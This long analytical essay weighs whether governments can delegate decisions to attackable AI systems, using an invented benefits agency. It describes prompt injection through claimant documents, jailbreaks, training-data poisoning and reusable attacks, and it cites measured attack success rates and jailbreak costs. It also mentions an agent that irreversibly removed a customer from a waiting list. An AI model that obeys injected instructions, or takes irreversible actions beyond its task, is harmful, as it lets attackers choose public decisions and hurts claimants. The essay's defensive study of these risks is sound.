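# Whether AI systems can be trusted to govern when no system is fully secure

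## What it means to delegate public decisions to a system that can be attacked

A state delegates a public decision to an AI system when it gives the system a part in deciding, for example, who receives a benefit, which firm wins a contract, whom an inspector visits or whether a weapon fires. The system may make the whole decision or only summarise a file for an official. Debate about such systems usually concerns their accuracy and fairness, but security is a separate matter. A system that gives the right answer 99 times in 100 in ordinary use may still give the wrong one whenever someone tries to make it do so, and no AI system in use today can resist every such attempt.

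Governments already use AI in public decisions, although the security problem remains unsolved. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), published on Schneier on Security, concludes that people are already governed "with" AI, but that anyone being fully governed "by" it is unlikely soon. Private insurers in the American Medicare programme use algorithms to approve and deny coverage, and a federal appeals judge has used AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in a statute. Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a preprint on government chatbots, cites about 3,000 AI systems in the US federal government, compared with 710 documented uses in 2023, although "systems" and "uses" may not be counted the same way.

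### Four levels of delegation

How much an attacker can gain depends on how much the system decides without a person. It can advise an official, recommend a course of action, decide subject to review, or decide alone. Britain has documented an example at or near each level, partly because the UK government requires departments to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that has a "significant influence" on a decision with public effect.

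The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses a language model in an advisory role. The model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that officials given the summaries in the pilots reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. Technical specialists checked every summary before an official saw it and rejected 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) stated that officials cannot use it to decide a claim and must still read all the evidence. Norris mentioned regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, but did not mention specialists checking each summary,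 as they had in the pilot.

Advice of this sort can still shape the outcome. EIN, an immigration-law information service, reported a legal opinion that the Home Office's asylum tools create new text for the official to consider, rather than just pointing to material in the file as an index would. Anyone who could distort that text would have some influence over the decision, even if the official were conscientious.

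A system that recommends goes further and proposes what to do. IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) uses business rules to include or exclude Home Office records that meet set conditions, then suggests the next immigration action, which staff accept or reject. The Home Office gave this account to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection and freedom of information in Britain. Privacy International, a campaign group, alleged in an August 2025 complaint reported by Computer Weekly that "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The Home Office's account suggests otherwise, but if the allegation is right, IPIC is closer to making decisions than the word "recommends" implies.

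The nearest documented case of a decision subject to review involves Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose illness or disability limits their work. People who apply online describe their condition in their own words. *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, a record from the Department for Work and Pensions, describes a tool that helps staff match those descriptions to medical conditions. The Independent reported that the tool picks the closest entry on a central list and the result feeds an automated registration of the claim, before an agent reviews the case and makes the final decision. The department reports that 87% of the matches are correct, so about one in eight is wrong even without an attack. This is only a partial example of the level, because the software settles the medical label and the registration but not the award.

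Software alone grants some applications for Britain's Electronic Travel Authorisation, which many visitors need before they travel. Under the Home Office's staff guidance, *Electronic Travel Authorisation* (2026), the software grants an application automatically if it can verify the applicant's identity and finds nothing adverse. A person takes over when identity is in doubt, when Home Office records hold something adverse, or when the applicant declares a criminal record or involvement in terrorism, extremism or war crimes. The software never refuses an application. The Home Office issued 24.8 million authorisations between October 2023 and the end of 2025, according to its *Electronic travel authorisation* factsheet, though a person will have handled some of them. Travellers who object to automation can apply for a visit visa instead, according to the Home Office's *Electronic travel authorisation*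 privacy notice. Some welfare benefits are also granted automatically. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), from Data in government, gives the example of Warm Home Discount rebates on energy bills, which households receive without having to do anything.

A rule that software may approve applications but not refuse them protects honest applicants from a wrongful automated refusal. It does much less against an attacker, because an attacker wants approval. Applicants whom the software approves have one calendar month to ask for a human review, but nobody with a fraudulent approval has a reason to ask. The limited scope of the authorisation is a better protection, since it lets its holder travel to Britain but the holder still needs permission to enter on arrival.

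### An invented benefits agency

None of these systems puts a language model in sole charge of large sums of public money, so the running example is an invented agency that uses a language-model system to decide 1,000,000 benefit claims a year. The system reads the documents claimants send in, such as medical letters, payslips and tenancy agreements. The average award is £2,000.

In another ministerial answer, *Social Security Benefits*, Western (2025) said that the British benefits department, DWP, does not use AI to replace human judgement in determining or denying a payment. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a tool that flags claimants' messages in the Universal Credit system that may need a fast response. Staff used to do this by hand, which took more than 24 hours. The department considered using large language models for the tool but does not currently do so. The invented agency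 therefore goes further than current British practice, though British practice could move in that direction.

If a system handles a million claims of £2,000 each, wrongly paying one in a thousand costs £2 million. An attacker could also make the system reject people who qualify. The loss of £2,000 to a household with no other income is hard to compare with the same loss to a treasury.

### The vocabulary of security

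Security specialists have established terms for the parts of this problem. The definitions here come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which compiles its glossary from its published standards.

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. NIST's *vulnerability* entry covers weak procedures and internal controls as well as software mistakes. By that definition, a reviewer's habit of approving whatever appears on the screen is a vulnerability, just as a programming error is. NIST's *threat* entry defines a threat as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through a system. For the benefits agency, a gang that sells doctored medical letters is a threat, and the system's tendency to accept them is a vulnerability.

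A system's attack surface is every point where someone could feed in, alter or extract something to change what the system does. NIST's *attack surface* entry places those points on the system's boundary. For the agency, that boundary includes the page where claimants upload documents, the store of past cases the model learned from, the channel a supplier uses to send updates, and the screen where staff change settings.

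NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do. It defines residual risk as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The definition doesn't limit how large that portion can be, so somebody has to judge whether it is tolerable. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision, by a person with the authority to make it, to operate with a stated residual risk.

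The residual risk is hard to state because an average over last year's attacks can badly understate the risk for this year. Suppose that 1% of the agency's million claims carry an attack, and that the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, is also 1%. The resulting 100 false awards would cost £200,000 a year, which many finance ministries would tolerate. But all the claims go through the same software, so a trick that works on one may well work on the next. If the 10,000 attackers come to share a method that never fails, the cost rises to £20 million without any change in the system.

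### The routes into an AI system

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by what they can reach, from a member of the public typing questions to an insider with access to the logs. For a public body, there are five possible routes of attack, each illustrated here with an example from the invented agency.

- Ordinary software flaws: a bug in the claims website lets an outsider change the bank account on an approved award.
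- The text the system reads: a claimant's letter contains a sentence that the model takes as an instruction to approve the claim.
- Its training data: someone plants false cases among the past decisions from which the model learns, and it comes to favour claims of a certain kind.
- Its suppliers: the agency installs a model or software component that a third party altered before delivery.
- Its operators: an employee with access to the settings loosens a check for a friend's claim.

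Software flaws, suppliers and corrupt insiders were problems for government computing long before AI. Training data is a newer concern, specific to systems that learn their behaviour from examples. In prompt injection, someone places text in material that a language model reads, and the model treats that text as an instruction. This works because these models do not reliably separate the material they are working on from their instructions. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model break the rules its operator set, for instance by getting the agency's system to disclose another claimant's file. Natanzi and Tang note that the two overlap, since an injected instruction may be meant to jailbreak the model.

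An agency can patch a website, vet a supplier and divide an employee's powers between two people, but it has to read what claimants send in order to assess their claims. Each year the invented agency invites documents from up to a million people it does not know, some of whom could gain £2,000 by misleading it. Benefit offices have always received false papers, such as forged payslips, that deceive the reader about a fact. An instruction injected into a document can go further and take control of the AI system that reads it.

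The harm an attack can do depends on what the system has the power to do. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same piece of text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database. Choosing how much to delegate is therefore also a security decision. If the system only writes summaries, the official who reads them may catch a manipulated one, but if it makes the decisions itself, money may be paid out before anyone checks.

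### What "trust" can mean

Trusting a system may mean only relying on it, as the Home Office relies on its software whenever a traveller receives an authorisation that no official has looked at. Reliance describes what an organisation does, and it does not require a good reason. A department may rely on a tool because the tool is cheap or because the backlog has left it little choice.

Relying on a system is different from having evidence that justifies the reliance. Confidence justified by evidence is called assurance, and it always applies to a particular property. The Home Office set six questions for its asylum pilots, covering productivity, decision quality, unintended consequences, whether the tools supplied the necessary information, how users felt and whether the tools saved money. None dealt with deliberate manipulation. The results provide some evidence that the summaries save time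 and, in a small sample, left the quality of decisions about the same. They provide no evidence either way about whether an applicant or an insider could deliberately distort a summary. These questions were fair for a feasibility pilot, but a minister could not cite the answers as evidence of security.

Trust can also mean being able to hold someone to account, which involves finding out what happened, making a responsible person answer for it and getting the decision put right. Natanzi and Tang list accountability as an objective of security, alongside secrecy and correctness, and include in it audit, the ability to reverse an action and a clear assignment of responsibility. Accountability begins with disclosure, because people can't challenge the use of a tool they have never heard of. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* explains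 how to write published records for this purpose. An attack can damage accountability as well as the decision. For example, an employee who loosens a check for a friend may also be able to alter the log that would have shown it.

A public body can have one of these kinds of trust without the others. The benefits agency might have a thoroughly tested system but no official who answers for its mistakes, or it might never test its system against attack but publish every error and compensate every victim. Much of the debate over AI in government concerns which kind of trust is needed before a system may decide, and what to do when the evidence for it is incomplete. Some argue that a human official should make the final decision whenever an attacker could subvert the system. Others argue that no institution has ever been fully secure, so a government may delegate a decision once someone with the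 authority to do so has measured, recorded and accepted the remaining risk. A third view is that the government should assume some attacks will succeed and limit the system's powers, so that a subverted system can do little damage before people notice and undo it.

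## The case for withholding final authority

Attackers can break into most government computer systems, so anyone who would withhold final authority from AI on security grounds has to explain how AI is different. One difference is that an agency can't reliably stop a language model from following instructions in the documents it is assessing, and whoever writes those documents may therefore be able to choose the decision.

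### How a language model reads a claim

When a claim reaches the invented benefits agency, its software joins the agency's instructions to whatever the claimant sent in. In the instructions, the agency lists the conditions for an award and asks whether the claimant meets them. The software splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model uses all these numbers to calculate which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until it has produced an answer.

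In a standard model, a token starts with the same numbers wherever it occurs, as Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues explain in *ASIDE* (2025), so those numbers don't record who wrote it. The word "approve" starts out the same whether it comes from an agency's rules or a claimant's letter, and the model has to infer from context whether to act on it. Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to ignore any instruction inside them. This helps, but the markers are also tokens in the same stream, and the training only makes the right behaviour more likely. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking by how the text sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

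Models can confuse data with instructions even when no one is attacking them. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measured this with 9,160 harmless test cases. In one, the model had to judge whether a passage about a product launch was positive or negative, but the passage ended by asking what a group of crows is called. A model that separates data from instructions would judge the passage and ignore the question. The researchers also placed each stray request among the instructions, where the model should answer it. Of the requests a model answered there, the score was the share it ignored when they appeared in the data. No model tested scored highly, and the usual remedies either made little difference or made the models worse at their tasks. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

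A different design can narrow the gap. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent each token of data, so that the model can tell data from instructions at the outset. Zverev and colleagues reported that separation scores rose by between 12 and 44 percentage points, depending on the model. Average attack success rates fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard test, but were still 28.1% on another, down from 45.6%. The missing boundary is partly a matter of design, although nobody has yet built a complete one into a language model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) offers a proof that models of the standard design can't have a complete boundary. The proof does not cover systems in which a separate policy engine makes the decision.

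### How a database keeps them apart

Databases used to have a similar problem. Suppose staff at the benefits agency look up claims by surname. A badly written program builds a command that includes whatever they type and sends it to the database. Someone who types part of a command instead of a surname can then change what the database does. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases.

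Parameterised queries solve the problem. The program sends the database a command with an empty slot for the surname, and supplies the surname separately. The command's structure is fixed, so the database can only treat whatever fills the slot as a value to look up. If someone types a command instead of a surname, the database searches for a claimant with that name and finds none.

This works because a database does not have to interpret a surname. The agency, however, uses a language model to interpret a claimant's letter and let its contents affect the decision. A slot that stopped the letter from influencing the model would also stop the model from assessing the claim.

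### The inherently confusable deputy

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took up this comparison in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argued that engineers who treat the two attacks as the same problem will choose the wrong defences. Inside a language model, he wrote, "there is only ever 'next token'". He thought there was a good chance that nobody would ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

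He proposed thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A deputy here is a program that acts for someone while holding powers that person lacks. The idea comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. When a customer named the billing file, the compiler used its permission to replace the bills with debugging notes.

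Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using "capabilities", a kind of software key that identifies a file and permits the holder to write to it. A customer who wanted the compiler to write debugging notes to the billing file would have had to give it a key to that file, and no customer had one.

David C argues that engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but cannot repair a language model in the same way. The benefits system holds the agency's power to award money, and it reads text from both the agency and the claimant. It cannot reliably distinguish the agency's instructions from the claimant's.

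He recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If the agency's model can authorise payments, the agency should plan as though claimants could authorise them too. He wants ordinary code, outside the model, to limit what the system can do. He also suggests logging enough activity to spot attackers while they are still practising, and distrusting any product whose seller claims it will "stop" prompt injection.

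He also commends a rule that came out of an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's own. Claimants can't award themselves a benefit, so a model reading a claimant's letter shouldn't be able to award one either. The model could still summarise the letter or recommend a decision, but someone or something else would have to make the award. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

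David C wrote that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. This does not amount to a ban. He did not specify which uses he meant, and he did not discuss benefits, procurement or the use of force. A department that cites him as a reason to withhold authority still has to show that its own decision cannot tolerate the risk.

Limiting the model's tools will not always reduce the risk enough. In the working draft *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) points out that such limits can stop a hijacked system from leaking files but not from giving a corrupted verdict. His example is a hidden instruction to review a paper favourably. A benefit decision is the same type of verdict. If the agency pays whenever the model returns "eligible", an attacker only has to make the model return that word.

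### What a reusable attack costs

In the earlier example, the benefits agency lost £200,000 a year to 10,000 attacks, each with a 1% chance of success. If those chances are independent, the number of false awards would fall between 80 and 120 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so the finance ministry could budget for them as a shop budgets for theft.

The loss becomes unpredictable once attackers can share a working method. Suppose there is a 30% chance in a given year that someone finds a reusable attack, and that 50,000 claims use it before the agency detects it. The expected loss is 0.3 × 50,000 × £2,000, or £30 million, which is 150 times the earlier figure of £200,000. This is an average, and the agency would lose nothing to reusable attacks in seven years out of ten and £100 million in each of the other three. The yearly chance of a reusable attack would have to fall to 1 in 500 to bring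 the expected loss down to £200,000.

The 30% and the 50,000 are invented, and faster detection would shrink the second number. But there is evidence that attacks on language models can be reused. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through material the models had to read. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and across several families of models.

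However, the organisers also published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen, an openly available model, but failed on every closed model, meaning those whose developers keep the internals private. The competition tested coding, computer use and similar tasks, but nothing like the work of a benefits office, so it can't supply the missing 30%. It does undermine the assumption that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A department that knows only its system's average attack success rate can't tell whether it faces the £200,000 problem or the £30 million one.

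### What authority does to the attacker and the deputy

The number of attacks also depends on what the system has the power to do. An attempt with a 1% chance of winning £2,000 is worth £20 on average, hardly worth an evening's work. A method that wins £2,000 every time, used on 50,000 claims, is worth £100 million, and a gang could sensibly spend several million pounds looking for it. The method would be worth much less against a system that only advised officials. A department can therefore pilot an advisory system, see few attacks, and learn little about those that will come once the system decides alone.

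The incentive to attack a system grows with the value of what it controls. A company bidding for a £50 million contract has more reason to manipulate the system that scores the bids than any claimant has to manipulate the one that decides their claim. If the system controls weapons, the attacker may be a hostile state with a professional staff and no need to make a profit. Similarly, Rescorla writes that each capability added to an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software, makes it both more useful and more dangerous. The decisions that a government would gain most from automating may attract the most capable attackers.

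The state also cannot punish a system that an attacker has subverted. The risk of dismissal and prison deters some caseworkers from taking bribes, but a model has no job or liberty to lose. The agency using the model can retrain it or switch it off, though neither step deters anything. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) lists "accountability gaps" among the risks of AI agents.

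The state loses the deterrent inside the office, but the police can still pursue whoever sent the doctored letter, and Parliament can still question the minister who approved the system. When Hardy asked who was to blame for the lost billing file, he found that the compiler's code had been correct when it was written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler an extra permission. By the same reasoning, the blame for a subverted benefits system belongs largely to whoever gave it the power to pay. Losing the internal deterrent matters most when the outside attacker is anonymous or abroad.

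### Who holds this view, and how firmly

Zverev and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the lack of separation makes language models "generally unsuitable for safety-critical tasks". A year later, in *ASIDE*, Zverev and a partly different group used the milder word "problematic" to describe the models for such tasks.

National cyber security agencies are cautious about AI agents but leave room for their position to change. In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They see a place for agents in repetitive, well-defined, low-risk work, and the Directorate's summary advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The agencies also want a person to approve any action "where the cost of error is high",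 as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Their examples are technical, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, but wrongly stopping someone's benefit payments could also meet that description.

Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the agencies advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The Australian Signals Directorate repeated the low-risk advice in August 2026 after an incident that involved no attacker. An agent carrying out a user's request had removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. A public body that gave a similar agent control of a housing list would have to worry about such accidents as well as sabotage.

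Rescorla accepts most of the premises but does not draw the conclusion. He writes that nobody knows how to secure these systems completely and that a model's behaviour becomes untrustworthy once it reads anything from a third party. He also thinks AI is far too powerful to abandon, and says the best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and limit the damage. Together, these sources support withholding final authority from language models, at least for now, where an error would be grave or hard to reverse, but they do not support keeping the models out of government.

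### Whether the argument forbids too much

Governments already depend on software that attackers can subvert, including tax systems and voting computers. SQL injection led to breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record, and all three kept using databases. Britain's travel authorisation software grants applications that no official has seen. Power stations and waterworks have used automatic control for decades. It would be absurd to bar a system from making decisions merely because it could be subverted, since much of this would then have to stop.

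Its defenders can reply that ordinary software fails in a more manageable way. Rescorla describes such software as a set of rules whose behaviour is largely predictable, especially in normal use, whereas even an AI system's designers can't reliably predict how it will respond to a new input. Engineers who find a flaw in ordinary code can usually identify and correct the faulty lines. SQL injection did enormous damage for a decade, but parameterised queries could prevent it, and the attack is now rare on websites. The travel authorisation software applies fixed conditions, and in a properly built system an applicant's input can't change them.

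Official guidance on industrial control draws a similar distinction. Nine agencies from seven countries contributed to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers systems that control physical equipment. The agencies note that engineers have long used statistical models and other algorithms in critical infrastructure, but they concentrate on machine learning and language models because these raise more complex safety and security questions. Even so, they advise operators on how to use these systems rather than telling them not to.

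Ordinary software has never been fully secure, so the possibility of subversion isn't enough reason to withhold authority. The case for withholding it has to rest on four features together: strangers with a stake in the decision supply the input, the system may act on that input in ways its designers can't predict, no known repair removes the weakness, and one successful method may work thousands of times. A language model that decides benefit claims from claimants' own letters has all four. Some systems that use no language may have them too, since Rescorla reports that nobody yet knows how to prevent attacks in which someone alters an object so that image-recognition software mistakes it for something else, such as a weapon. A program that pays a fixed rebate to every household on a list has almost none of these features, so the argument gives no reason to take that decision away from it.

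## The case for accepting a managed risk

Governments know that forgers copy passports, companies lie on tax returns and officials occasionally sell permits. They still issue passports, collect tax and grant permits because stopping would do far more harm than the abuse does. People who would accept a managed risk from AI reason in the same way. No state has ever run on fully secure systems, so a minister who waits for one will never delegate anything. The minister would do better to find out how much risk remains once the protections are in place, and what it would take to reduce it further.

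Supporters of this view can accept that no one knows how to stop a claimant's letter from hijacking the benefits system and still think the agency should use the system if the expected harm is small compared with the gain.

### What the state gains by taking the risk

Suppose the invented agency's system saves caseworkers half an hour on each of its million claims a year. That is 500,000 hours, worth £12.5 million at £25 an hour, and most claimants would probably get their money sooner. The routine attacks in the earlier example cost £200,000 a year, so the system would still be well worth having. The reusable attack has an expected cost of £30 million a year, which is more than the system saves.

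Some legal scholars defend algorithmic administration on its merits. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued that American agencies could use machine learning, even to decide individual cases, within existing constitutional and administrative law. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued that human decision-making is also opaque and prone to error, so an agency should compare a digital system with the human process it would replace rather than with an ideal. Refusing to delegate also has drawbacks, including slow decisions and mistakes that a better system would have avoided. But a system can be more accurate on honest claims without being harder to fool.

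### The engineer's procedure

Engineers manage security risk with a procedure that they repeat for as long as a system runs. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out the American version for federal computer systems.

The benefits agency would start by listing threats, such as a gang with doctored medical letters or an employee who can change the settings. For each threat it would estimate how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. It would then choose among four responses:

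- Avoid the risk, for instance by keeping claims that depend on free-text letters away from the system.
- Reduce it, by adding checks or capping what the system can pay.
- Transfer it, through insurance or a contract that makes the supplier cover losses.
- Accept it, and operate with what remains.

Most agencies would combine these, and some risk would remain whatever they chose. Transferring risk is less useful to a state than to a company, because a supplier can reimburse the treasury but can't undo an eviction that followed a wrongly refused claim.

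A named person then has to accept the remaining risk. In the federal procedure only the "authorizing official" can do so, and NIST does not allow that official to delegate the decision. The official may refuse permission to operate, or grant it with conditions and an expiry date. The official can drop the expiry date only if monitoring is good enough to keep the decision under review. Accepted weaknesses stay on record, and staff watch for changes that would make them more serious. If the benefits agency's supplier released a new version of the model, for example, the agency would have to check whether the old estimates still held.

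The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) adds requirements for US agencies that use AI. Agencies must have a process for independently reviewing "high-impact" uses before anyone accepts the risk, and must stop using a system if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. They must also test such systems before deployment, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements but must publish the waiver. The rules exclude AI that is part of a national security system, where a successful attack might do the most damage.

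Requiring an official's signature means that someone has to describe the remaining risk before the system runs and answer for that description later. This doesn't make the system safer, but it provides some of the accountability that a subverted model can't. If the official has no credible estimate of the risk, the signature only records a guess.

### As low as reasonably practicable

An agency that accepts some risk still needs a rule for when to stop spending on protection. British safety law has such a rule, developed for physical danger. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, applied it to nuclear power stations in a 1988 document meant to move beyond the idea that things are either safe or not safe.

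The rule requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. A precaution is therefore compulsory even when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

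An inspector usually checks whether a firm follows established good practice. A new technology may have none, in which case the firm has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it, working from first principles. An agency that lets a language model decide claims would be in this position. If its regulator followed the approach of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, the agency also could not cite a tight budget as a reason to skip a precaution, because ONR does not consider whether a firm can afford one.

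How much counts as "gross" is a matter of judgement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, covered sites with major chemical hazards and mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefits. The test may also change. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce made a relevant recommendation in November 2025, and *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) says it has important ramifications well beyond the nuclear industry.

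The benefits agency has less reason to favour safety so heavily when only public money is at stake. Paying £3 million to save the treasury £300,000 would be a poor use of taxes, but paying that much to protect claimants from losing their only income might be reasonable.

ALARP also has an upper limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. The lowest contains "broadly acceptable" risks, which people treat as trivial. People tolerate risks in the middle region in return for some benefit, provided someone has assessed them properly, keeps them as low as reasonably practicable and reviews them periodically. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefit, and HSE would rule out the activity unless its operator could reduce the risk or there were exceptional reasons for the activity to continue.

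HSE puts the upper limit for members of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and the boundary of the broadly acceptable region at 1 in a million. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE calls these figures guidelines and notes that the upper limits "rarely bite", since most industries do much better.

None of these figures applies to a wrongly refused benefit, so the agency would have to choose its own limit. It might decide that no eligible claimant should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of losing a payment because of an attack. If all million claims came from different eligible people, that would still allow 100 wrongful refusals a year. The limit would stop the agency from accepting more wrongful refusals to save more on staff.

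### Making an attack cost more than it yields

Someone who wants money will attack only if the expected takings exceed the cost. A defender can therefore deter thieves without making theft impossible, by raising the cost of an attack or reducing the takings.

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, has built a security programme for AI around accepting a managed risk. His *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) offers a proof that no fixed set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unwanted requests, can stop every hostile prompt. He takes this as a reason to keep changing the guardrails. The proof doesn't show attackers how to find a prompt that works, and a prompt that got past the old rules may fail once they change.

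NIST published Vassilev's three-part programme on 9 June 2026. The first part is constant work by red teams, people who attack a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before anyone hostile does. Competitions can supplement these permanent teams. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes one. The second part is to update the guardrails continuously against whatever the red teams find. The third is to limit the impact of successful attacks and recover quickly, because Vassilev expects some to succeed.

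He wants to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He concedes that this may be expensive and would provide only partial security. He also acknowledges that attackers of language models have an advantage over attackers of ordinary software, because finding an unknown flaw in software has often taken the resources of a state, whereas human language offers practically limitless ways to disguise a harmful request.

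Whether the programme can work depends on the resources an attack takes. Most security tests measure only the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of tries, as if every try took the same resources. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measured the computing that attackers used. They ran three kinds of jailbreak against ten models and recorded the average computing each jailbreak had used per request by the time half the harmful requests had succeeded.

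The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an openly available model. Size means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. One attack was an automated search that needs access to the model's internals, and the other used ready-made templates. Computing is measured in trillions of arithmetic operations, and success rates are for attacks of up to ten steps.

| Model size | Search: computing | Search: success rate | Templates: computing | Templates: success rate |
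|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The search took 20 times as much effort against the largest model as against the smallest, but the templates took only 2.8 times as much and nearly always worked. An attacker with a choice would use the templates. Extra safety training did not reliably make attacks harder either. In one 4-billion-parameter model, it raised the effort needed for the template attack slightly, from 21.2 to 24.5, but made the model more vulnerable to the search. After that training, the effort needed for the template attack still varied about fivefold between types of harmful request, so the benefits agency could learn little from an average over all types about the easiest way to obtain a false award.

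Attackers can also save money by preparing an attack on a small model and using it on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, 15% of the harmful requests succeeded, and more computing power did not raise that share much.

In absolute terms, the attacks cost very little. Running the search on 200 harmful requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or one to three minutes per request. Even twenty times that computing cost would not deter anyone hoping for £2,000. However, the researchers tested only small models, and no closed frontier models. They also left out the attacker's skilled labour, which may cost far more than the computing. On the other hand, they did not test adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change the attack to suit it. Such attackers would probably have spent less to succeed. The study gives defenders a better way to measure robustness,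 but it doesn't show that anyone has yet made attacks on language models too expensive to be worthwhile. For now, the benefits agency has a better chance of reducing what an attack yields than of making attacks too expensive.

### Catching a reusable attack early

The expected loss of £30 million was based on a 30% yearly chance that someone finds a reusable attack, and 50,000 false awards before the agency notices. If the agency notices after 500 instead, the expected loss is 0.3 × 500 × £2,000, or £300,000. A year in which someone finds an attack then costs £1 million instead of £100 million, although the model is no harder to fool.

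Faster detection should also make attacks less frequent, because a gang would spend far less looking for a method worth £1 million than for one worth £100 million. The 30% would probably fall too, at least for attackers who want money.

Random checks could detect an attack this early. Suppose staff choose 1% of approved claims at random and confirm the details with the doctor, employer or landlord. The chance that they pick none of 500 false awards is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. If they recognise only half the false awards they check, the chance of missing them all rises to about 8%. Staff would make at most 10,000 checks a year, which at four hours each would cost £1 million. The £200,000 lost to routine attacks and the £300,000 expected loss from reusable ones bring the total to £1.5 million, well below the £12.5 million saved on staff.

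The agency would have to design the checks carefully. Staff who read only the system's summary may be misled by the same letter that misled the system. A single false letter also looks like ordinary fraud, so someone has to notice that several share a pattern. False awards keep going out during a check, and a gang that knew about the checks might submit 20,000 claims in a day. The agency normally receives about 2,700 a day, so it should notice the surge, but noticing it helps only if the agency holds payments long enough to investigate.

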